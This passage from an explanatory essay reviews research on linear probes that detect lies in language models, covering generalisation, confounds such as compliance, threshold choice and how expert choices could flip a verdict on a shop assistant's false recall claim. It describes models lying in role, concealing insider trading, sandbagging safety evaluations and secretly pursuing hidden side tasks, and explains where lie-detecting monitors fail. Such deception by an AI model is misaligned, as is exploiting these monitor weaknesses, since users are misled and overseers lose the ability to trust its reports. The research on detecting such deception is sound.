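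*How well do truth probes generalise?* measures how well a probe trained on one dataset works on others, using Llama-2-13b-chat. A probe's "recovered accuracy" on a test dataset is its accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset itself. If the best probe is 90 per cent accurate and one trained on another dataset is 81 per cent accurate, the recovered accuracy is 90 per cent.

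In the middle and late layers, 36 per cent of probes recovered more than 80 per cent on average. The fitting method made little difference, except that linear discriminant analysis did badly. The training dataset mattered more. Probes trained on statements that join two city claims with "and" generalized far better than probes trained on the other simple statements in the comparison. The best probe, a difference-of-means probe at layer 21, recovered 92.8 per cent. It was trained on a dataset for sorting encyclopedia entries by subject, which an expert looking for a truth probe would probably not have tried first.

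These figures are evidence for a shared representation of truth, but the measure can make a weak probe look better than it is. If the best probe trained on a dataset reaches only 60 per cent accuracy, random guessing, at 50 per cent, recovers 83 per cent of that accuracy. The datasets also fell into clusters that matched the three papers they came from. The prompts were phrased differently in each paper, so part of what carried over between datasets may have been the phrasing.

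Haller and colleagues changed the wording while keeping the content. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar a reworded statement was to the model, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

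If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if the probability is 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

They fitted more than 2,000 probes to ten models and retrained each probe on the altered statements. Poor results would then suggest that the model itself no longer clearly separated true from false, not just that the probe had learned the wrong wording. On simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, linear and neural-network probes both started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. As perplexity rose, both lost accuracy at nearly the same rate, so the more flexible neural-network probe gave no real protection. Using a larger model didn't help either, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model degraded fastest.

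Translation was an exception to the pattern. It lowered AUROC sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a probe will be reliable on a statement.

The heater sentence probably has low perplexity, because the shop's own model wrote it and it contains no typos. But the experts' test statements may differ in style from the assistant's answers. If one expert wrote template sentences and the other collected real customer-service replies, their probes could differ in accuracy even if both sets of statements covered the same recalls.

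### Eight probes and fifteen false personas

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives the most direct evidence that training data can determine the verdict. The researchers evaluated eight published linear probe designs on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. They also tested one of these designs after adapting it for conversations.

They wrote instructions for 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Each persona got about 100 yes/no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. For example, the model denied that the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set when it answered as a helpful assistant, but said that the government had faked the landing when it answered as a "staunch conspiracy theorist". The final dataset has 1,486 questions. Each of the three models gave one true and one false answer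 to every question, for a total of 8,916 answers.

The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, even if the persona it is playing would believe the answer. They chose this definition because a false answer can harm the user whatever persona the model adopts. One could instead define a lie by the persona's beliefs, as one could for the role-play that Lampinen and colleagues studied, and a probe that follows the persona would then be right.

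In the first test, each answer kept the instructions that had produced it. Every true answer followed "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one followed a persona's instructions, so a probe could do well without detecting truth. In the second test, the researchers placed both answers after the same persona instructions, as if the model had written both in that role, so a probe could not use the instructions to distinguish the true answer from the false one.

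The first two numeric columns below give AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on these two tests. The last three columns come from tests in which truth conflicts with another property.

| Training data | Separate instructions | Same persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare facts about cities and translations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts as chat messages | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
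| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" after answers about cities | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
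| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: chat facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With separate instructions, the "Did you lie?" probe and the probe trained on facts as chat messages score almost the same, at 0.901 and 0.899. Under the same persona, the "Did you lie?" probe falls to 0.328, which means it usually ranks the false answer higher, while the other probe scores 0.885. Two experts who had each validated one of these probes only with separate instructions would both have had good evidence for trusting their probe, but could then have reached opposite verdicts.

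The drop might have come simply from inserting true answers that the model hadn't written in the persona's role. To check, the researchers placed both the true and false answers after the helpful-assistant instructions instead. The false answers were now the mismatched ones, but the "Did you lie?" probe rose to 0.991, so its performance depended on which answer suited the instructions.

The probes also differ in token position and layer, so the table doesn't fully isolate the effect of training data. The researchers separated some of these effects for the probe trained on bare facts. With the same training data, reading the end-of-turn token instead of the statement's last token raised its AUROC under the same persona from 0.607 to 0.898. Presenting the facts as chat messages then changed it very little, but adding the forced wrong answers to the training data raised it to about 0.975.

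### Likelihood, belief and compliance

The researchers built three test sets to find out what the probes were detecting. Each set has a confound, which is a property that usually accompanies truth and that a probe may learn instead. In each set, every true answer lacks the property and every false answer has it.

The likelihood test uses simple questions about numbers, such as whether 11 is prime. In earlier rounds of the conversation, the model earns a point for each false answer and gives almost only false ones, so it assigns a higher probability to another false answer than to the true one. Ordinarily the true answer is more likely, as it was in 83 per cent of pairs with separate instructions in the persona data.

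In the persona-belief test, the model plays a character such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The instructions let the model agree or disagree with her, so if it falsely answers 13, it matches her belief without following an order.

The compliance test uses sums with a required answer format. For example, if the instructions require square brackets, the true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the instructions, and the false answer appears as "[11]", which follows them.

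On Llama, every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on compliance except the one trained on "Are you being deceptive?", which had reversed scores on other tests. This is probably because developers train chat models to be honest, so honesty and obedience go together in ordinary conversations. Many probe training sets also include instructions on whether to lie, and the label can be easy to predict from these.

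This confound could easily affect the heater dispute, because a probe that detects compliance would give a verdict that depends on the shop's instructions, not on what the model represented about the recall. Suppose the shop had told its assistant to reassure customers about products in stock. The false claim that the heater has not been recalled would comply, so the probe would tend to return "represented as true". If the shop had told it to report all recalls, the same claim would break the instructions, and the probe would tend to return "represented as false".

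The new probe in the last row of the table got perfect scores on all three tests, but the researchers had built it to remove these confounds. Its training data include conversations in which the instructions demand a false answer. For example, the instructions say "always answer with No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data contain both answers, with "Yes" labelled as honest. In these examples, the false answer is therefore both the more likely one and the one that follows the instructions. The researchers say the perfect scores are unsurprising.

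Its 0.976 under the same persona is better evidence, because the personas and their questions weren't in the training data. But the true answers in that test are the unlikely and disobedient ones, as in the forced-answer training examples, so the result doesn't show how the probe would perform under a confound that nobody has thought of. The probe was weakest on fictional worlds, and on Gemma 3 27B its AUROC for a British wizard under the shared instructions was only 0.693.

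The Gemma results also undermine some apparent successes on Llama. The probe trained on facts as chat messages fell to 0.668 under the same persona on Gemma 3 27B and to 0.215 on Gemma 4 31B. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests with at least 0.990 but scored 0.171 under the same persona, so a property those tests don't cover must have caused the low score.

### Disqualifying a probe

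The experts' conflicting verdicts should not get equal weight, because some probes are better than others. Changing the sign fixes a probe that is always reversed, but neither sign is correct for a probe that scores 0.901 when the true answer suits the instructions and 0.328 when it doesn't. That probe's verdict on a disputed sentence deserves little weight when the instructions are uncertain. Its expert could have missed the problem during ordinary validation because, according to the online forum post *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, researchers commonly validate lie detectors on datasets closely related to the training data.

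In the heater case, the experts could collect other products whose recall status the shop's model reliably gets right in a neutral conversation. They could place true and false answers about each product, with and without "not", after the shop's actual instructions. They would then exclude any probe that ranked many of the false answers above the true ones, whichever side it helped, and they could do this without scoring the heater sentence.

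The choice of tests also affects which probes pass. If a court required the probes in the Llama table to reach 0.8 under the same persona and to exceed 0.5 on the likelihood and persona-belief tests, five would qualify. If it also required more than 0.5 on compliance, only the new probe would remain, and that probe's designers wrote the compliance test. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict given information scored 0.032 on compliance but 0.901 under the same persona, where the false answer was also the obedient one. The compliance test, which has the model follow a rule about brackets, may therefore be a poor proxy for playing a role, and an expert could fairly object if her probe were excluded for failing it.

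Her objection would be much weaker if the probe failed on recall answers under the shop's instructions, since those are the conditions of the dispute. Passing that test wouldn't prove that a probe detects truth, as the "Did you lie?" probe's results on Gemma 4 illustrate. But if one expert's probe passes and the other's fails, the court has a reason to prefer the first expert's verdict, regardless of which side it favours.

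## How the decision threshold turns a score into a verdict

A probe that passes such a test ranks true recall answers above false ones, but the expert must choose a threshold before the probe can give a verdict on the heater sentence. AUROC can't determine that threshold because it depends only on how the statements' scores rank against each other, so two probes with the same AUROC can return very different verdicts.

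*Beyond Liars' Bench* used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. In its test on wrong answers in a harmful context, three probes at an early layer of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B separated lies from honest answers about equally well but flagged very different shares of the lies. Logistic regression (AUROC 0.64) flagged 96 per cent, the two-direction probe (0.64) flagged 39 per cent, and the difference-of-means probe (0.62) flagged none. The difference-of-means formula has no offset, so its scores may all have fallen on one side of the threshold.

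A high detection rate doesn't show that the threshold is good either. At the same layer, the follow-up probe flagged every lie about being human or an AI, but its AUROC was only 0.54. Because every lie scored above the threshold, any honest answer below it scored lower than all the lies. With an AUROC of 0.54, at most 54 per cent of the honest answers can have done so, which means the probe flagged at least 46 per cent of them too.

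### The default of 0.5

A threshold of 0.5 is the right choice if the probe's output is a real probability and both kinds of error are equally bad. Let p be the probability that a claim is a lie, A the cost of calling an honest claim a lie, and M the cost of missing a lie. Calling the claim a lie has the lower expected cost when

p > A / (A + M)

The threshold for calling a statement a lie is 0.5 if a false accusation and a missed lie are equally bad, and it rises to 0.8 if a court thinks a false accusation is four times as bad.

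A probe's output is the probability that an answer is a lie only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that 62 per cent of the answers it scores at 0.62 are lies. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), calibration varied between datasets, and the probes mostly underestimated the stakes of conversations.

Calibration also depends on how common lies are. Suppose half the training answers were lies, but only one in 20 of the shop assistant's answers is. If the scores of lies and of honest answers otherwise keep the same distributions, the odds for an answer at 0.62 become

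(0.62 / 0.38) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.086

which is a probability of about 8 per cent. Nobody knows how often the shop's assistant lies, so the two experts could defend quite different corrections.

### Thresholds from validation data

An expert can instead try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one that works best. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reran the early truth probe from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying* (2023). On 245 statements that the language model OPT-6.7B had written, the original final-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.76. Its accuracy was 0.62 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.71 with thresholds chosen on held-out data (0.87 on average). The corresponding accuracies in the rerun were 0.64 and 0.73. A statement with an output of 0.7 would count as true at a threshold of 0.5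 but false at 0.87.

Azaria and Mitchell used another rule when they asked the model directly whether statements were true. The model was biased towards "true", so they divided its probability for "true" by its probability for "false" and classified a statement as true if the ratio was above average. This corrects for the bias but makes the verdict on each statement depend on the other statements in the set.

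Which threshold works best depends on the measure used. Suppose one threshold catches 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 20 per cent of honest answers, while a stricter one catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 2 per cent. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the first, at 0.85 against 0.84. But if one answer in 20 is a lie, ordinary accuracy is much higher for the second, at 0.97 against 0.81. An analyst could therefore justify either threshold by choosing the respectable measure on which it scores higher.

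The choice of threshold can have a large effect on other kinds of classifier. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of childhood pneumonia classifiers, moving from a threshold of 0.5 to a validated one changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average, more than the choice of network did. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a detector of malicious prompts and found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

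### A fixed false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations

A third method sets the threshold without labelled lies, which are hard to collect. The expert scores a control set of answers she takes to be honest and puts the threshold where only a small share of them exceed it. *ArtifactBench* (2026), which evaluates detectors of AI-generated music, caps this share at 5 per cent. Because it also has labelled positives, it can choose the threshold within that limit that catches the most AI-generated tracks. It then freezes that threshold and also reports the AUROC and the results at a threshold of 0.5.

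Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained a probe on an instruction pair and averaged its scores over each answer. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill's team aimed for a threshold that would flag 1 per cent of answers in Alpaca, a set of ordinary assistant tasks, and reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers. Natarajan and colleagues add that AUROC was above 0.96 on tests of behaviours such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations.

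Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the reported detection rate only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the described method. The method averages the scores within each answer and sets the threshold at the level that 1 per cent of answers exceed. The code instead pools the tokens from all the answers and sets the threshold at the level that 1 per cent of tokens exceed. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

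Short answers could produce such a gap. Suppose 98 of 100 honest answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 0.3, while the other two have two tokens each and average 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 flags one honest answer in 100, as intended. But the short answers contribute four of the 9,804 pooled tokens, so a threshold that flags the top 1 per cent of tokens falls below 0.3. This lower threshold catches more lies, but it also flags both short answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

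A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, even if computed correctly, applies only to answers like those in the control set. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe with the same instruction pair, trained on Gemma 2 9B, flagged many innocuous pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when the model played a Boeing spokesperson and had to say whether the company knew of software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not flag that answer. The shop's assistant also speaks for a company, so a threshold set on Alpaca could flag far more than 1 per cent of its honest answers.

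A threshold can also be too high, so that the probe misses most lies. The balanced accuracy of Cooney and colleagues' version of this averaging probe fell to 0.52 on their concealing models. If its false-alarm rate there was still 1 per cent, it caught about 5 per cent of the lies, since (0.05 + 0.99)/2 = 0.52. The probe ranked lies moderately well, but nearly all of them scored below the threshold.

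Balanced accuracy near 0.5 can result from a badly placed threshold or from a probe that ranks lies and honest answers poorly. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) reported near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings, according to Cooney and colleagues. A probe that flags nothing scores exactly 0.5 even if it ranks lies above honest answers, and a new threshold could fix that. But *Beyond Liars' Bench* notes that one of the original benchmark's probes had an AUROC of 0.12 when Llama 3.3 70B denied hazardous knowledge. No threshold can fix that probe, because most lies score below most honest answers.

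### When the ranking transfers but the threshold doesn't

A probe's scores can all shift together between datasets, which leaves AUROC unchanged but alters how many answers a fixed threshold flags. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a compliance probe across 20 subject areas, fitting it in one and applying it in another. Average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 to 0.943. A threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms produced a median of 7 per cent in other areas, but in the worst twentieth of cases the rate was at least 26 to 31 per cent.

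Resetting the threshold on the new data often recovers most of the lost performance. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) kept its probe's direction fixed and chose a new threshold for each dataset, which improved results by 2.7 to 23.7 per cent. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. Where the share of "ready" cases had changed, resetting the threshold with eight labelled videos closed 92.7 per cent of the gap between the old threshold's accuracy and the best achievable. However, even the best threshold beat a rule that always answered "not ready" by at most 0.028, so most of the recovered accuracy came from matching how rare the "ready" cases were.

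Tuning the threshold also works only if the probe generally scores true statements higher than false ones. When Servedio and colleagues tested truth probes on models' answers to trivia questions, tuning the threshold brought no significant gain. For Llama 2 7B at the middle layer, accuracy was 0.594 with the default threshold and 0.587 with the tuned one.

In the heater case, the experts could reset the threshold with a few recall answers whose status they know. This is probably better than using one from Alpaca, but with only eight answers, replacing one or two of them could move the threshold past the heater sentence's score.

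### One score and three control sets

Suppose both experts use the same deception probe, and the heater sentence scores 0.62. A higher score now suggests a lie, so a score above the threshold gives the verdict "represented as false". The experts agree to allow 1 per cent false alarms and disagree only about which of three control sets to use, each with 1,000 answers. The figures are invented.

| Control set | Threshold | Verdict on the heater sentence | Control answers above 0.62 |
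|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.50 | Represented as false | 3 |
| The assistant's answers about prices and delivery | 0.60 | Represented as false | 8 |
| The assistant's true answers about product safety | 0.71 | Represented as true | 24 |

The two experts use the same model, probe and permitted error rate but reach opposite verdicts. The customer's expert can argue that general chat is the published standard, while the shop's expert can argue that questions about safety raise the score even when the assistant answers honestly, so only safety answers make a fair comparison.

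Describing a score below 0.71 as "represented as true" also overstates what the score shows. If the probe catches 73 per cent of lies at that threshold, 27 per cent of lies and 99 per cent of honest answers score below it, so a score below the threshold is real evidence of honesty. If the probe catches only 5 per cent of lies, the figures are 95 and 99 per cent, and a score below the threshold is almost no evidence of honesty.

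The experts could drop the verdict and report the score with its rank among the control answers. Méloux and colleagues' p-value formula, with control answers in place of random networks, gives (1 + 3)/1,001 = 0.004 for general chat, and 0.009 and 0.025 for the other two sets, assuming no ties. The court would then see that the heater sentence scores unusually high in every comparison, and that the verdicts differ because the arbitrary 1 per cent cutoff falls between 0.009 and 0.025. Ranks also stay the same if an expert rescales her scores. Natarajan and colleagues use a simpler adjustment, subtracting the median Alpaca score, but the difference doesn't show how unusual the score is unless one also knows the spread.

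A rank of 0.025 describes only how honest answers score, so it does not mean there is a 97.5 per cent chance that the assistant lied. The court also needs to know how known lies score. If 240 of 1,000 known lies about product safety score above 0.62, scores that high are ten times as common among lies as among honest safety answers. If only 30 do, the score is little evidence either way.

A small control set also leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. If an expert has only 100 honest answers and sets the threshold at the highest score among them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 3.6 per cent. If ten of 1,000 honest answers score above the threshold, the range is roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per cent.

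Reporting a rank still requires choosing a control set. Safety answers from the shop's own assistant are a good choice because they most closely resemble the disputed claim, but they are also the hardest to verify. Even a true answer can be dishonest if the model represented it as false. Ten such answers with high scores could use up the whole 1 per cent allowance, raising the threshold and making a real lie about the heater look ordinary.

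## How published studies have made and reported these choices

An expert asked to justify her choice of layer or control set would probably cite published studies. Recent studies report many of their choices, but those choices vary so much that either side in the heater case could find a precedent for the one it preferred.

An expert who tells a court that she used "the Goldowsky-Dill probe" hasn't fully specified her method, because teams that copied Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-pair probe have used different settings. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilt it at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B, with a penalty of 10 on large weights, to check that its own code worked. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) followed the same approach with a penalty of 1,000, and picked the layer that best separated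 honest from deceptive examples in a dataset called EvilMath. Natarajan and colleagues found that a penalty of 1 worked best. The three penalties may not be strictly comparable, because different code can scale the penalty differently.

### Eleven studies compared

The table below also includes two studies that combine a probe with a conversation. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, had models play a game in which they were supposed to tell an ally a secret number, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the wrong one. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe to models' first answers to short questions and then tracked the probe's score as the user replied.

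| Study | Layer | Tokens | Probe type | How chosen | Choice separate from the test? | Alternatives reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* | 18 to 36 of Llama 3.3 70B, one per probe | As in each original paper; end-of-turn token for the new probe | Linear, mostly logistic regression | Earliest layer with the best validation score; role-play data for two probes | Yes | Early layers for those two probes; variants of the new probe |
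| Natarajan and colleagues | 20 of Gemma 2 9B | Mean without the last five | Logistic regression | Sweep of 2,000 probes at layers 20, 25 and 31 | Yes for the best all-round probe; no for the best probe per dataset | Effect of each choice |
| *Telling FIBS* | Six, from 30 to 90 per cent of the model's depth | Last token before the end-of-turn token, or all tokens of the last two turns | Four types | Even spacing | Layers fixed by rule | All four types |
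| *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* | One per model, such as 27 of 62 | Last of answer | Logistic regression | Best layer after excluding the first 30 per cent | Data include a validation split | Small neural network; range of plausible best layers |
| Poulis and colleagues | Every layer | Last | Logistic regression | No single layer chosen | Not needed | All layers |
| Jayabahu | Final layer for the main results | Last of prompt | Logistic regression | Same layer throughout | Not needed | Results by layer |
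| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Best layer for each model | Mean | Logistic regression | Five best layers first, then type and token rule | Tuned on transfer between its own datasets | Three types and three token rules |
| *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* | Best of all layers | All but the last five in training; mean over the response in testing | Logistic regression | Best separation on EvilMath | EvilMath is separate from the training facts | One setup described |
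| *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* | Every layer | Last before the answer | Logistic regression; two directions | No single layer chosen | Not needed | All layers, both types |
| *Try training token-level probes* | 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B | Four rules | Logistic regression | Penalty with the best test score | No | Other penalties |
| Tran | Last layer | Mean over the answer | Logistic regression | One definition, frozen after the first answer | Main analysis reuses the same questions | Small neural network; held-out questions |

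These studies aren't a random sample, so the table can't show how common each practice is. All eleven use logistic regression for at least one probe, which makes it close to a convention. There is no such convention for choosing layers or tokens. An expert could cite Tran for using the last layer, Natarajan and colleagues for using layer 20, and several studies for using either the last token or an average over tokens.

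Researchers can avoid choosing a single layer and token position by reporting results for all the ones they test. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which looks for signs of hallucination in Hinglish, reads every layer at two positions, just before the answer and at its end, because earlier work disagreed about which was more informative. This gives 58 activations per response for one of its models and 66 for the other two. An expert who used this method would still have to explain to the court how she combined 58 readings into one verdict.

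Natarajan and colleagues give the most detailed reason for holding a choice constant. In their sweep, the wording of the instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUROC, against 2.7 per cent for the layer, 2.5 per cent for the training facts and 0.6 per cent for the token rule. Results were similar on Llama 3.3 70B, where the wording explained 71 per cent. They therefore varied the wording and kept the rest constant. But their three layers were all from about the middle of the model or later, so the sweep doesn't show that the layer is unimportant in general, and it couldn't have detected a reversal like the one Poulis and colleagues found in early layers.

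The table has no column for the threshold because most of these studies rely mainly on AUROC, which doesn't require one. An expert who has to deliver a verdict will find much less precedent for choosing a threshold than for the other choices.

### A rule that picked layers 4 and 5

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* normally used the earliest layer with the best score on validation data held out from the training set. For the two probes where this rule gave layers 4 and 5, it instead used layers 22 and 36, which did best on a set of role-play conversations. The appendix gives each probe's AUROC at both layers.

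| Probe | Layer | Separate instructions | Same persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| "Honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

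The exception was reasonable, because a probe on an early layer may be able to tell two instructions apart by their wording, so a perfect validation score there is weak evidence that it detects lies. Using later layers also follows the original designers' procedure. The researchers were comparing these probes with one of their own, and they describe the exception as an advantage for the rival probes.

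The measured effect was more mixed. Moving the first probe from layer 4 to layer 22 improved its results on two tests and worsened them on three. Moving the second probe from layer 5 to layer 36 changed its result on the test with separate instructions from near chance to strongly reversed. The role-play data also resemble the persona tests more than most probes' training data do, so the exception gave these two probes a kind of help that most of the others didn't get.

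Suppose the shop's expert evaluates a probe that the customer's expert has used, and does not disclose the exception. She could report layer 4, where the probe scores 0.645, and call it little better than guessing. Or she could report layer 22, where it scores 0.170 on the compliance test, and show that it usually ranks false answers above true ones. Both figures are accurate. If her report mentioned only the general rule, the court would assume that she had applied it to every probe, and the other side would have no reason to ask for the second set of results.

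### A probe with its direction reversed

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the "Are you being deceptive?" probe from a single question by subtracting the activation at "No" from the activation at "Yes". According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, most people would expect the opposite direction, and the designers chose this one because of their empirical results.

When the training data consist of one question and two answers, they give very little indication of which sign of the probe's output means "true". Labelled examples can determine the sign, and choosing the better of two signs is far less likely to produce a good result by chance than choosing the best of 80 layers.

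But the right sign on one dataset can be wrong on another. At layer 36 of Llama 3.3 70B, the published sign gives 0.196 with separate instructions and 0.956 on compliance, while the opposite sign would give 0.804 and 0.044. An expert could defend either sign by citing the test on which it works. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe scored between 0.38 and 0.56 on all five tests, so neither sign would have worked well.

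With a threshold of 0, reversing a probe's sign reverses every verdict, including the one on the heater sentence. An expert who reversed the sign should therefore disclose that she did so, which labelled examples persuaded her, and whether she had already scored the heater sentence. A reader who saw only "the difference between the activations at 'Yes' and 'No'" couldn't tell whether she had corrected an error or chosen the sign to get the verdict she wanted.

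### Settings chosen on the test data

The forum post *Try training token-level probes* describes a brief research sprint. Its author trained probes with several penalties on large weights and kept the one that scored best on the test data, though he wrote that he should have used a third, separate set to choose. He estimated that choosing on the test data had only a small effect, because the test scores barely changed with the penalty. This shortcut is reasonable in a quick test of whether a method works at all, and readers can discount the result accordingly.

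However, the post also notes that for the probes trained on averages or last tokens, the pattern of scores within a sentence depended "quite a bit" on the penalty. Test accuracy can stay almost the same while the scores of individual tokens change a lot. In the heater case, an undisclosed choice of this kind could inflate the reported accuracy only slightly but change the score at "recalled" and therefore the verdict. Readers could not tell from the accuracy that the verdict depended on the choice.

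The author also discloses selection choices that few expert reports would include. He describes the displayed examples as "lightly cherry picked" and says he passed over some probes with stronger penalties because their visualizations were less clear.

Natarajan and colleagues deliberately chose instruction pairs using test data, to find out how well a probe could do if the kind of deception were known in advance. Across ten datasets, the standard pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best all-round pair, chosen on 150 examples that they never reused, reached 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset by its result on that same dataset, which they call a "post-hoc oracle", gave 0.797. Their further experiments on synthetic data suggest that targeted probes can often beat the standard one when the kind of deception is known beforehand.

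An expert who reported 0.797 without the label would make her method look much better than it is, since she could expect only 0.721 from an honest choice. She could also say, as the researchers do, that a targeted pair beat the standard one on all ten datasets, but that is weak evidence that the targeted pairs are better. If the 23 targeted pairs were no better than the standard one and the scores differed only by luck, the best of the 23 would still win on a given dataset with probability 23/24, and on all ten with probability (23/24)^10, or about 65 per cent. The size of the gains is stronger evidence, since luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.374 to 0.697 on one dataset.

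*Telling FIBS* tried three follow-up questions for catching AI agents that secretly worked on a second task. For one benchmark, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. For the other, they asked about "a hidden side task", because less specific questions caused false alarms in long episodes. That wording is sensible for a monitor designed for a known threat, but it names exactly what the benchmark contains, and the reason for choosing it suggests that the researchers had already seen how the questions performed on long episodes.

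### A changed layer and a refitted probe

Some choices are easy to miss even when researchers disclose them. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar trained probes on ordinary honest and deceptive answers and tested them on answers in eight styles, such as pirate, robotic and sarcastic. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the mean AUROC over the styles was 0.485, which he calls a "complete collapse". When he added four of the styles to the training data, the AUROC on the other four recovered to 0.983. He concluded that the probe had failed because its training data were too narrow.

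But Kumar had also re-selected the layer for the second experiment, moving from 27 to 34. At layer 34, the probe trained without styled examples already averaged 0.918 over the eight styles. It scored 0.998 on the robotic style, compared with 0.429 in the first experiment. If the new layer explains this improvement, it accounts for most of the recovery, and the styled examples for much less. Kumar discloses the change in a table caption and in the limitations, and points out that the comparison within the second experiment is fair because both probes use layer 34. The layer may not be the whole explanation, because the 4-billion-parameter model's average without styled training also rose, from 0.759 to 0.910, and he mentions a new layer only for the larger model.

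The data give little guidance on which layer is best. When Kumar resampled them, the plausible range for the best layer in the 27-billion-parameter model ran from layer 9 to layer 61, out of 62. Two researchers could therefore both accurately report using "the best layer" for this model even if their layers were 50 apart.

Jayabahu found that refitting a probe had a comparable effect. He gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, and trained probes only on conversations with allies, in which the model should tell the truth. AUROC on the rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when he fitted a new probe for each version, and from 0.875 to 1.000 when he fitted one probe on a reference version and applied it unchanged to the other 14. On one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the reused probe 0.986 on the same conversations, although both classified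 new ally conversations perfectly.

In conversations with allies, the true number and the number the model is supposed to give are always the same, so labels from those conversations can't determine which of the two a probe has learned. With a rival, the two are opposites. In the heater case, one expert might fit her probe on honest answers given under the shop's exact instructions, and the other on honest answers given under standard instructions. Each could call her approach more careful, and perfect validation scores on honest conversations wouldn't show which probe to trust.

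### Whether an outsider could repeat the analysis

Nearly all of these studies used models that anyone with enough computing power can download, and several teams have released their code. This allowed *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* to rebuild an earlier probe as a check. But Jayabahu, who published his code and aggregate results, didn't keep the scores that would show whether his probes trained on both allies and rivals also worked on new ally conversations.

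A probe reading on a developer's closed model is much harder to check. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a probe based on the answers "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?". The method is simple enough for anyone to copy, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* rebuilt it on three open models. When true and false answers followed the same persona instructions, AUROC was 0.325 on Llama 3.3 70B, 0.116 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.916 on Gemma 4 31B. All three models are newer than the original work, so these results neither confirm nor refute it.

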